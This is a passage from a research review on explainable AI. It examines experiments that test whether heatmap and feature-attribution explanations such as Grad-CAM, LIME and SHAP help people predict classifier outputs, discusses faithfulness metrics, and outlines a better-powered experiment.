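Colin, Fel and colleagues report the largest of these experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 720 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Participants had to learn to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The explanation groups saw heatmaps on the study images but never on the test images. The study images stayed available during the test, so participants had less to remember. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so the practice effect in Hase and Bansal's design could not inflate the gains.

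The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that untrained people cannot tell apart by shape. The third labelled photographs of red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, a large public collection, and often confused the two. The husky and fox classifiers were wrong on half the images that people saw, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

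The experiment tested six attribution methods. Five use the classifier's gradients. One of these, Grad-CAM, produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. The sixth method, Occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time. A control group saw heatmaps from a program that marks eye-catching parts of an image and ignores the classifier.

Colin and colleagues measured each method's utility as the accuracy of people who studied its explanations divided by that of people who studied the same images without explanations. A utility of 1 means no benefit. The table shows utility over the three rounds, with the percentage-point simulation gain in brackets.

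| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 (+20.9) | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.90 (−6.3) |
| Occlusion | 1.22 (+13.3) | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.92 (−4.5) |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 (+12.4) | 1.13 (+9.8) | 0.93 (−4.4) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 (+9.5) | 1.11 (+8.3) | 0.98 (−1.3) |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 (+4.0) | 1.13 (+9.6) | 1.00 (+0.1) |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 (+4.1) | 1.05 (+4.5) | 0.95 (−3.2) |
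| Control | 0.95 (−3.0) | 1.02 (+1.6) | 0.94 (−3.8) |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad produced statistically significant gains on huskies and wolves, as did Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on leaves. No method helped on foxes. People can therefore learn a lot about a classifier from attributions, at least when it relies on one cue that is easy to see, such as snow.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group's results that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and a review of research on heatmaps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), repeats this conclusion. The evidence for it is weak, because the control group did slightly worse than people without explanations on two tasks but slightly better on the third, and Colin and colleagues do not report that any of these differences was significant.

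### Deletion scores and utility

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deletion, which removes the pixels an explanation scores highest first. The faster the classifier's confidence falls, the more faithful they considered the explanation.

They found no sign that methods with better deletion scores were more useful, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. On huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the best by deletion. Deletion scores also did not explain why every method failed on foxes. Two other metrics, insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better. Insertion adds pixels back in order of their scores, and μFidelity checks whether the summed scores of randomly chosen pixels match the effect of removing them.

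This counts against the simplest version of the first view, in which a better faithfulness score means a more useful explanation. But each task has only six methods, and six points say very little about a correlation. If the measured correlation among n methods is zero, the 95% interval for the true one is approximately

$$\pm\tanh\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For n = 6 this is ±0.81, so a strong relationship in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Pooling the tasks adds data points, but the same six methods appear in each task.

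A missing correlation may also mean that deletion measures faithfulness poorly. Deletion replaces pixels, which creates off-manifold inputs. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that such a metric is biased towards explanation methods that use the same replacement internally. In their experiment, both Occlusion and Integrated Gradients replaced pixels with zeros.

The experiment also did not test LIME or SHAP. Of the methods it did test, occlusion is the most similar to them, since it too changes the input and measures how the output changes. Occlusion was the second most useful method on huskies and wolves.

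### Where a classifier looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues looked for another reason why heatmaps failed on foxes. They first tested whether simpler heatmaps were more useful, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file. This was true for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

Their preferred explanation is that an attribution shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not which features it detects there. A heatmap can show that a classifier relies on an animal's ears without showing whether it responds to pointed ears or broad ones. When two classes look alike in the highlighted region, knowing the region helps people very little in predicting the classifier's output.

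To test this, they calculated how similar the regions each method highlighted in the two classes would look to a person. On foxes, all six methods had similarity scores between 0.38 and 0.41. On huskies and wolves, the scores were between 0.24 and 0.31, and the ranking of methods from least to most similar regions almost exactly matched their ranking from most to least useful.

Colin and colleagues suggest that attributions may stop helping above some level of similarity. This is plausible, but one result weakens the evidence for it. On leaves, Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411, slightly higher than any method's score on foxes, and still raised accuracy by 8 points.

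The similarity score may also partly measure faithfulness. The husky classifier relied on the background, so a faithful map highlights snow in one class and grass in the other, which look very different. A map that wrongly highlights the animals shows similar fur in both classes. Low similarity could therefore mean that the method found the right cue, in which case the strong correlation on this task would support the first view.

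The account fits the second view, because the attribution correctly identifies which part of the image matters, but the participant needs to know what about its appearance matters. The account should apply to LIME's highlighted image patches, but it applies less well to tables and text, where the explanation names the feature and usually its value, such as a doctorate or the word "funny".

### Highlighted words in text

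Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested LIME itself. Online workers saw a film review or a newsgroup message with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the output of a small neural network. The network labelled reviews as positive or negative and messages as being about Christianity or atheism. Five workers judged each explanation, giving 15,300 judgements.

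LIME selected the words to highlight using either 500 or 5,000 altered copies of the text. A second method deleted one word at a time, a third used the network's gradient, and a baseline picked words at random. Nguyen measured faithfulness by deleting words in order of their scores until the network changed its label. The switching point is the share of words deleted by then, and a lower one means the method better identified the words that mattered to the network's label.

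| Source of the highlighted words | Reviews: switching point | Reviews: people correct | Messages: switching point | Messages: people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4% | 52.2% | 88.8% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 19.7% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 6.6% | 85.1% | 25.9% | 76.1% |
| Deleting single words | 6.4% | 86.8% | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 6.4% | 85.1% | 22.3% | 79.0% |

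The results on reviews fit the first view. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of LIME, which had the same display and differed only in the amount of sampling. With more copies, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points on reviews, which is unlikely to be chance, and by 2.1 points on messages, which could be. Sampling error may therefore matter on long texts, as the earlier calculations suggested. But 5,000 copies is already LIME's default for text, and no other method was much better on reviews, so people who use the default settings have little more to gain from better sampling.

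Across individual explanations, Nguyen also correlated the share of workers who guessed the network's output correctly with a second deletion metric, the average fall in the predicted label's probability as the top ten words are removed. On reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.15 when the network was right, and 0.29 and 0.37 for its two kinds of mistake. The link was probably stronger for mistakes because workers could not guess the output from the review itself. On messages, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.34.

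A faithful explanation can mislead, as one message from the atheism newsgroup shows. The network confidently assigned it to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "discussions". Deleting a few of these words changed the label, so the explanation scored well on faithfulness. Workers saw no connection between most of the words and Christianity, read the message, and wrongly guessed that the network had chosen atheism.

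In a regression on the film reviews that controlled for the network's confidence and whether it was right, a switching point 10 percentage points lower was associated with people's accuracy being 3.7 points higher. The switching point and the two controls together explained only 18% of the variation in accuracy. A fifth of the explanations analysed were random words, which did badly on both measures, so the relationship may be weaker among real explanation methods.

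The main flaw is that workers could see the highlighted words in a text while guessing its label, which Hase and Bansal designed their own test to avoid. Highlighted words such as "brilliant" and "terrific" give the label away, and deleting them also changes the label fastest, so part of the correlation comes from the study's design. When Hase and Bansal, and later Arora and colleagues, tested people without explanations in view, LIME's benefit on reviews was close to zero.

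*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) found a similar contrast. LIME was the best method at picking words specific to the predicted label, but no method was impressive at revealing how the model behaves. The workers in Nguyen's experiment always saw some highlighting, so a simulation gain can't be calculated from the results. Random highlighting may have distracted people and made the real methods look better by comparison.

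### A comparison of image explanations that includes LIME

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME with Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps mostly trace edges. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 classes of photograph, they saw three images with heatmaps, then estimated how often a classifier labels that class correctly and judged which of six further images it would label correctly.

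The table shows three measures of faithfulness and the two human results. Monotonicity measures how closely the pixels' scores track the rise in the model's confidence as the pixels are put back.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
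| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Images judged correctly | 63% | 61% | 60% |

People did significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME on both tasks, though only by about 3 points. Kares and colleagues emphasise that Guided Backpropagation had the best metrics overall while Grad-CAM helped people most. The results for LIME fit the first view better, since it came last on two of the three faithfulness measures and on both human tasks. Both observations are weak evidence, because three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a metric unrelated to human performance would match the human ranking one time in six.

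Kares and colleagues then tested whether, within each method, people made smaller errors on classes whose heatmaps scored better on faithfulness. They ran nine tests, one for each combination of three faithfulness metrics and three methods. Better scores went with significantly smaller errors in two tests, both using the deletion metric, and with significantly larger errors in two others. For LIME, a 0.1 improvement in the deletion score went with a 2.4-point smaller error, but the same improvement in the insertion score went with a 1-point larger error.

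With both LIME and Grad-CAM, people made smaller errors on classes whose heatmaps changed more when the researchers altered the image slightly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if instability were to blame.

All of these p-values are probably too small. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated hundreds of answers about the same 12 classes as independent evidence about the metrics. Some classes are easier to judge than others, and with only 12 classes, one easy class with unusual heatmaps can produce a correlation in either direction. Participants also judged whether the classifier was right, not which label it chose, and there was no control group without heatmaps.

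Several other papers report a weak link between automatic scores and human results, but they didn't test whether more faithful explanations go with better human prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. Their scores measured how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object, so a faithful map will score poorly if the classifier relies on the background. They also dropped SHAP after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful.

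Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, had 62 people identify emotions in photographs that showed only the highest-scoring pixels. The participants ranked three explanation methods consistently, unlike the automatic metric, but they did not have to predict the model's output. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2024), deletion and insertion scores correlated only to a limited extent with people's opinions of the explanations. Those opinions are a poor guide to how well people predict a model.

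### What deletion metrics leave out

Deletion, insertion and the switching point use only the order of the features, not the size of their scores. In the loan model, removing the home first lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1. Removing the job first lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4 and then to 0.1. SHAP scores the home higher, so its explanation gets the best possible deletion result, but any other pair of scores that ranked the home first would get the same result.

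These metrics therefore cannot detect the kind of error that misled the reader of the loan explanation. Monotonicity and μFidelity do depend on the size of the scores, but they measure only whether scores and effects rise and fall together. None of the experiments in this section measured local fidelity.

Deletion-based measures can also contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey distinguish "comprehensiveness", the fall in output when the top features are removed, from "sufficiency", the fall when only the top features remain. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 if a review contains "brilliant" or "superb" and 0.2 otherwise. A review contains both words, and the explanation highlights only "brilliant". The output stays at 0.9 whether that word is removed or is the only one kept, so the explanation looks worthless by comprehensiveness and perfect by sufficiency.

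The metrics depend on the model as well as the explanation. On Nguyen's film reviews, the rank correlation between the switching point and the network's confidence was between 0.81 and 0.93 for every method except random choice. A confident network changes its label only after many deletions, however good the explanation. The scores also differed greatly between reviews and messages. These results weaken the argument that low faithfulness cannot explain the failure on foxes, because that argument compares deletion scores across different classifiers and images.

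A poor metric hides a real relationship. If its errors are unrelated to everything else, the correlation that researchers observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times r_{\text{metric}} \times r_{\text{human}}$$

where the last two terms are the correlations of the metric with real faithfulness and of the human test with real understanding. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 shrinks to 0.24. An experiment would need about 130 explanation methods to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

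### From correlation to cause

Even with perfect metrics, a correlation would not show whether faithfulness itself improves people's predictions. Baer and colleagues point out that explanation methods also differ in how their maps look, how much they highlight and how complicated they are. These differences can hide a real effect. Suppose that each step up in faithfulness adds 5 points to people's accuracy, but that the more faithful methods also produce noisier maps, which lower accuracy by 5 points per step. Every method would then help equally, and the correlation would be zero even though faithfulness helped. Baer and colleagues suggest that complexity may explain the negative relationship in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

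In that experiment, Saliency was one of the two least useful methods on huskies and wolves but one of the two most useful on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its fine, speckled maps suit a classifier that relies on thin veins and leaf edges but obscure a large cue such as a snowy background. Grad-CAM's coarse maps have the opposite strengths. So people's accuracy can probably depend on how well a map's level of detail suits the cue, separately from how faithfully the method ranks the pixels.

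A positive correlation can also mislead when researchers compare explanations of different inputs, as Nguyen did, because some inputs may be easy both to explain and to predict. In a review full of praise, for example, any reasonable method finds the important words, and most people guess the label without help. Faithfulness and accuracy would then be correlated even if nobody looked at the highlighting.

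The correlations rule out the strong claim that the method with the best deletion score reliably gives people the most useful explanation. They cannot show whether people would predict models better from LIME or SHAP explanations if those explanations became more accurate while the display stayed the same. To find out, researchers have to vary the explanations' accuracy directly, as Baer and colleagues did with artificial heatmaps.

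## Whether raising fidelity improves human prediction

If people gain so little because explanations are inaccurate, more accurate ones should raise people's accuracy. In two experiments, researchers deliberately varied the accuracy of explanations, and people did better with the more accurate ones in both. But one experiment improved the explanations by changing the model, and the other used artificial heatmaps instead of LIME or SHAP. Nguyen kept the model and display the same and compared LIME using 500 altered copies with LIME using 5,000, but the highlighted words in that study could give away the answer.

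### Training a model to be easier to explain

Plumb and colleagues left LIME alone and changed the model. Their method, ExpO, adds to the usual training error a penalty for being hard to approximate with a linear function, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\,\mathcal{R}(f,N_{x_i})\Big]$$

Here L is the ordinary error on training example i, and γ sets the weight of the penalty R. To calculate R, the program draws random points around the example, runs the model on them, fits a linear function to the outputs and takes the mean squared difference between the function's values and the model's outputs. Training with this penalty makes the model nearly linear around each example, but the model can still curve over longer distances. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

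On seven datasets, the full method reduced LIME's error by at least about a quarter, and often by more than half, while the models predicted about as well as before or slightly better. On house-price data, LIME's average mean squared error fell from 0.14 to 0.057. For one house, the version that needs less computation reduced the error from 1.15 to 0.02. Plumb and colleagues had rescaled the prices to have a variance of 1, so an error of 1.15 means that the surrogate was typically wrong by more than a standard deviation. That house is an extreme case, since the error for five others was between 0.003 and 0.10 with ordinary training. ExpO made no difference for one of those five.

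In the user study, participants had to raise the model's predicted price for a house by a set amount. They changed one feature at a time by a fixed step and got a new LIME explanation after each step. Labels such as "Item 7" replaced the feature names so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. The display also hid the signs of the scores, and pressing "+" was supposed to raise the price by the amount shown. For five rounds, participants worked on the ordinary model and the ExpO model side by side, starting from the same house.

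Plumb and colleagues excluded six of their 60 participants, who had needed an extreme number of steps in some round. The other 54 reached the target in an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = .001). Of these, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. One participant complained that the ordinary model's predictions "seemed completely unrelated to how the price actually changed".

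### What changed along with the fidelity

Plumb and colleagues conclude that better fidelity and stability make explanations more useful. Their result is hard to interpret because a reader's predictions can improve when the model changes and the explanation stays the same. Suppose training replaced the loan model with its own linear fit, which starts at 0.025 and adds 0.35 for a job and 0.45 for a home. All four applicants would get the same decisions as before. A reader who subtracts the job's score from the output for (1,1) would now get 0.825 − 0.35 = 0.475 and correctly predict a rejection, using the same scores that led to the wrong answer before.

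A nearly linear model may also be easier to steer without any explanation, because equal steps have equal effects and participants can learn those effects by watching the price. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't separate the effect of an easier model from the benefit of better scores. Plumb and colleagues also tested a program that chose features using only the displayed scores, and it too needed fewer steps with the ExpO model. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to the participants, but the test doesn't isolate fidelity, because the program, like the participants, was steering a different model in each condition.

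The explanations also became simpler and more stable. For the house with an error of 1.15, all eleven features had non-zero scores under the ordinary model, compared with seven under the ExpO model. Across the housing data, the measure of instability between neighbouring inputs fell from 0.0047 to 0.0012, so what participants learned at one step was more likely to hold at the next.

The fidelity figures also have little to do with the numbers participants used. Plumb and colleagues measured LIME's error on points very close to the house, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each rescaled feature. Over such a short distance, a wrong slope hardly matters. A slope that is off by 0.3 adds only

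$$0.3^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0009$$

to the mean squared error. The average error of 0.14 must therefore come almost entirely from the surrogate's overall level, and indeed LIME's error at the house itself was also 0.14. Participants did not need the surrogate's level, because the screen showed them how the price changed. They needed the slopes. ExpO probably did make the slopes more accurate, since it straightens the model over a wider range than the one used for testing, but the drop from 0.14 to 0.057 doesn't show by how much.

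Steering also differs from predicting because a participant who presses the wrong button can see the result and try again, while a participant in a simulation test has to commit to one answer. Some people may have benefited from bad explanations. Several who preferred the ordinary model said it let them reach the target quickly, and Plumb and colleagues suspect its predicted price sometimes jumped into the target range by luck.

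A small change would turn this into a test of prediction. Participants would state the new price before each press, and some of them would work on each model without explanations. The benefit of ExpO's explanations would be how much explanations improved prediction on the ExpO model minus how much they improved it on the ordinary one. This would remove the advantage of an easier model, but it would not separate fidelity from simplicity.

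### Heatmaps with a known error

Baer and colleagues avoided the problem of a changing model by not using a real model. Their 200 participants saw line charts of 200 points each and predicted whether an AI would label each chart A or B. Each chart was a random walk (a line that moves up or down by a random amount at every point) with a peak added for class A or a valley for class B. The added peak or valley took up 30 points at a random place, and people could hardly find it without help because the random walk produced similar shapes.

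A heatmap marked the peak or valley. To make it less accurate, the researchers moved the marked region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley, keeping its colours, size and smoothness the same. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for 20 more with the heatmap in view but no feedback. Afterwards they described the rule they thought the AI used.

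| Overlap of heatmap and feature | People | Correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People shown a heatmap with 70% overlap were 14.6 percentage points less accurate than those shown a perfect one (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). Nothing else on the screen differed, so this is the clearest evidence that errors in an explanation can cause errors in people's predictions. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was 6.6 points, but its interval runs from −1.7 to 14.8, so the experiment does not show whether small errors matter.

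Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold, since accuracy fell significantly as overlap decreased to 70% and then stopped falling. The results also fit a simpler account, in which accuracy declines steadily until it nears the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell about as much between 100% and 85% overlap as between 85% and 70%, and at 70% it was already close to 50%, so it had almost no room to fall further.

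The group with perfect heatmaps is also evidence for the third view. Of its 51 members, 23 predicted at least 80% of the charts correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. When asked for the rule, six described only the heatmap and not the line beneath it. Some charts may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, but that can't explain why some people did so much better than others with explanations of the same quality.

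These percentages are difficult to apply to LIME or SHAP. Every error in the experiment was a sideways shift, whereas LIME and SHAP can give the right feature the wrong size or sign. An overlap of 85% also has no equivalent in mean squared error, so nobody can place the two methods on this scale. And because every participant saw a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the bad heatmaps misled people or were just uninformative.

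### Explanations with no error

For a linear model, the coefficients are an exact explanation. If inaccuracy were the only obstacle, people who saw the coefficients should predict the model very well.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with New York apartment prices. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so that only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

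The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives

$$350{,}000 + 925{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}015{,}000$$

and the screen showed a prediction rounded to the nearest $100,000. People who saw these two coefficients guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups (p < .001). People who saw all eight coefficients guessed them least accurately of the four groups, including those who saw no coefficients at all. Both results recurred in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, although the researchers had not planned the comparison involving eight coefficients in advance.

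An exact explanation can therefore improve or worsen people's predictions of a model, depending on how much they have to process. The screen contained everything needed to calculate every answer correctly, so the errors must have come from how people read it. They probably had more to process than they would with SHAP, which has already multiplied each feature's value by its effect, so people only have to add the bars. But the result is still directly relevant to attempts to improve the fidelity of LIME and SHAP by showing more features.

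The coefficients also helped people predict the model's price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model had no adjustment for this mismatch, so its prediction was very high. People who could not see the coefficients guessed too low, apparently because they assumed there was an adjustment. In a pilot for a later experiment, people estimated the prices of new apartments before seeing the model's predictions. Those who had seen the two-feature model gave estimates closer to its predictions, evidently because they remembered how much it added for each bathroom and square foot.

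In the hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues, seeing the exact coefficients of a linear classifier did not clearly help people guess its output, but it did help them edit reviews to change that output. With the coefficients highlighted, participants flipped the classifier's decision on 36.7% of reviews, against 8.2% for people without explanations. On reviews without highlighting, they flipped 16.0%, against 15.0% for the control group, and lowered the classifier's confidence by 2.9 points more (interval −0.2 to 6.0). So people could use an accurate explanation while they could see it, but they carried little of it over to the next review, which contained other words with other coefficients.

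The most useful explanation for editing came from the linear imitation of BERT, which agreed with BERT on only 88.2% of reviews. Highlighting words based on this imitation raised the share of test reviews that people flipped by 7.3 points (interval −0.8 to 15.4), and adding a list of 40 telling words raised the gain to the 18.7 points reported earlier. The estimated effect was −4.4 points for LIME and 1.2 points for Integrated Gradients. The imitation describes BERT less exactly than a good local explanation should, but it applies to every review. The list also gave people words to insert, which highlighting cannot do.

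### Random and mismatched explanations

Researchers can also remove fidelity altogether while keeping the appearance of an explanation. Several experiments have done this, but most measured trust or success at some other task, neither of which requires being able to predict the model.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs, some with the help of a neural network's predictions. Some of those who got this help also saw one of three kinds of heatmap: one made from that network with Integrated Gradients, one made from a different network trained to rely on the background, or random blobs placed away from the face. The predictions came from the same network whichever heatmap people saw. The average error was 10.0 years without help and 8.4 with the prediction alone. With the three kinds of heatmap it was 8.0, 8.5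 and 8.7 respectively, and none of the differences between them was significant.

The bad heatmaps also did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the network's predictions. Participants rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. This shows that people often fail to notice a meaningless explanation. But participants could see the network's prediction and had no need to work it out, so these results don't show whether meaningless explanations are as good as real ones for predicting the network.

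Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured the fidelity of their explanations before showing them to anyone. Their classifiers labelled tweets as offensive or not, and each explanation highlighted four words in the tweet. When they gave a classifier only the four words from a faithful explanation, it returned its original label at least 97% of the time. With four random words, it did so between 72% and 77% of the time, depending on the classifier. Guessing would match the original label 50% of the time, so even the random words carried some information.

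In answers from 286 people, random highlighting reduced trust in a classifier that was right 76% of the time, but faithful highlighting did not. Both kinds reduced trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. Participants saw every label, so this study didn't measure prediction either. The fidelity check would make a good simulation test, though, if people took the classifier's place and guessed its label from the four words.

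*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave participants SHAP scores and asked them to classify how large a model's error was. Some also read a text, written by a language model, that explained the case, while others read a placebo, a text written about a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences were not statistically significant. The right text did make people significantly more confident than no text. Everyone saw the SHAP scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores themselves helped.

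In a large experiment that also used a placebo, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*) found that attributions helped people only marginally in making decisions and sometimes made the decisions worse. For predicting models, the nearest thing to a placebo is Colin and colleagues' control heatmaps, which had no consistent effect.

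### Designing a more decisive experiment

A better test would explain one trained model with one kind of chart and change only the accuracy of the scores. Income records with five features would suit this test because LIME seems to have helped people with that kind of data. Participants would see a person's record, the model's output and a score for each feature, then predict the output for an edited record. They would give a number as well as a yes or no, because a number also reveals errors that do not cross the decision threshold.

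The researchers would start from the linear function that best fits the model over the kinds of edits in the test, and then add errors to it. Suppose the displayed score for feature j differs from the best-fitting slope by δ_j, and the edits change that feature with a standard deviation of s_j. If the edits change features independently and the surrogate's average output stays correct, the mean squared error is

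$$F = F_{\text{best}} + \sum_j s_j^2\,\delta_j^2$$

The researchers could therefore set the error to any level above the minimum. The least conspicuous way is to swap scores between features, which leaves the same five bars on the screen but attaches some to the wrong names. They would have to choose the swaps at random for each record, because participants could learn to undo a consistent swap.

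Fidelity can fall without making people's predictions worse. Swapping the loan model's two scores raises the linear fit's error from 0.0056 to 0.0106, yet someone who adds the swapped scores to the intercept still gets all four decisions right, because neither fit's error moves an estimate across the threshold. An experiment on that model could therefore find no effect of fidelity even if people read the explanations carefully.

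Researchers could detect this problem before recruiting participants by running programs on the same prediction task. One program would add up the displayed scores, to show how well a literal reading predicts the model. Another would learn from solved examples, to show whether the scores contain the answer in any form. The researchers would then choose test items on which the programs' accuracy clearly rises with fidelity. During the experiment, the programs would receive exactly the same information as the participants.

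Some evidence suggests that a program's performance can forecast people's. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, explained an image classifier by showing people example images. They graded each set of examples by how likely a second network was to agree with the classifier after learning from that set. People predicted the classifier better with higher-graded sets when it was right (p < .0001), but the grade made no difference when it was wrong (p = .89), apparently because people expected the classifier to give the answer they would have given. Studies should therefore balance right and wrong outputs in their test items and report results for the two separately.

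The experiment also needs a group that sees exact SHAP scores. Results from the best-fitting scores can't distinguish the first view from the second, because those scores are designed to be accurate for the edits in the test. Exact SHAP scores have no sampling error but may still measure something other than the effects of those edits. The group that sees them would be the fifth, alongside one that sees no scores, one that sees the best-fitting scores and two that see degraded versions.

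### How many people it would take

Suppose that people are right 70% of the time with one set of scores and 75% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

independent answers. Answers from the same person are not independent. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes 20 answers per person.

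| Correlation within a person | Answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 2,430 | 122 |
| 0.22 | 6,500 | 325 |

The last row comes from Baer and colleagues. In their group with perfect heatmaps, individual scores had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If everyone had been equally able, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 10.3 points over 20 questions. This difference implies a correlation of about 0.22. The correlation was between 0.01 and 0.09 in their other groups, so 0.05 is a reasonable guess for explanations that few people can use, but it is too low for explanations that some people master and others do not.

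Asking each person more questions hardly helps when answers from the same person are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.22, 20 answers from one person give as much information as about 3.9 independent answers, and 100 give only as much as 4.4. First testing everyone without explanations would help more. If people's scores in that first round correlated at 0.6 with their later scores, adjusting for them would reduce the number of people needed per group by 36%, from 325 to about 210.

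Existing studies are far smaller. Hase and Bansal's figures for LIME probably come from three or four students each, and Arora and colleagues had about 25 people per group. Five groups of 325 make 1,625 people, fewer than half of the 3,800 that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited over four experiments. Paying each participant £3, as Baer and colleagues did, would cost a modest sum of about £4,900 before the recruitment platform's fees.

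### What each view predicts

The three views predict different results for people and for the trained program.

| View | Best-fitting scores compared with degraded ones | Exact SHAP scores compared with no scores |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation misdescribes the model | People and program both improve | People and program both improve |
| The attribution answers a different question | People and program both improve | Neither improves |
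| People do not extract the information | Program improves, people do not | Program may improve, people do not |

The result would probably be a mixture, and the design lets researchers measure its parts. Suppose that with the best-fitting scores, the program is right 90% of the time and people are right 70%. Of the 30 points by which people fall short of a perfect score, 10 reflect what the scores leave out and 20 reflect what people fail to get from them. If ordinary LIME scores lowered the program's accuracy to 85% and people's to 68%, better fidelity would raise people's accuracy by at most two points, and the first view would explain very little of their poor performance. If ordinary LIME scores instead lowered people's accuracy from 85% to 65%, most of their errors would come from the explanation.
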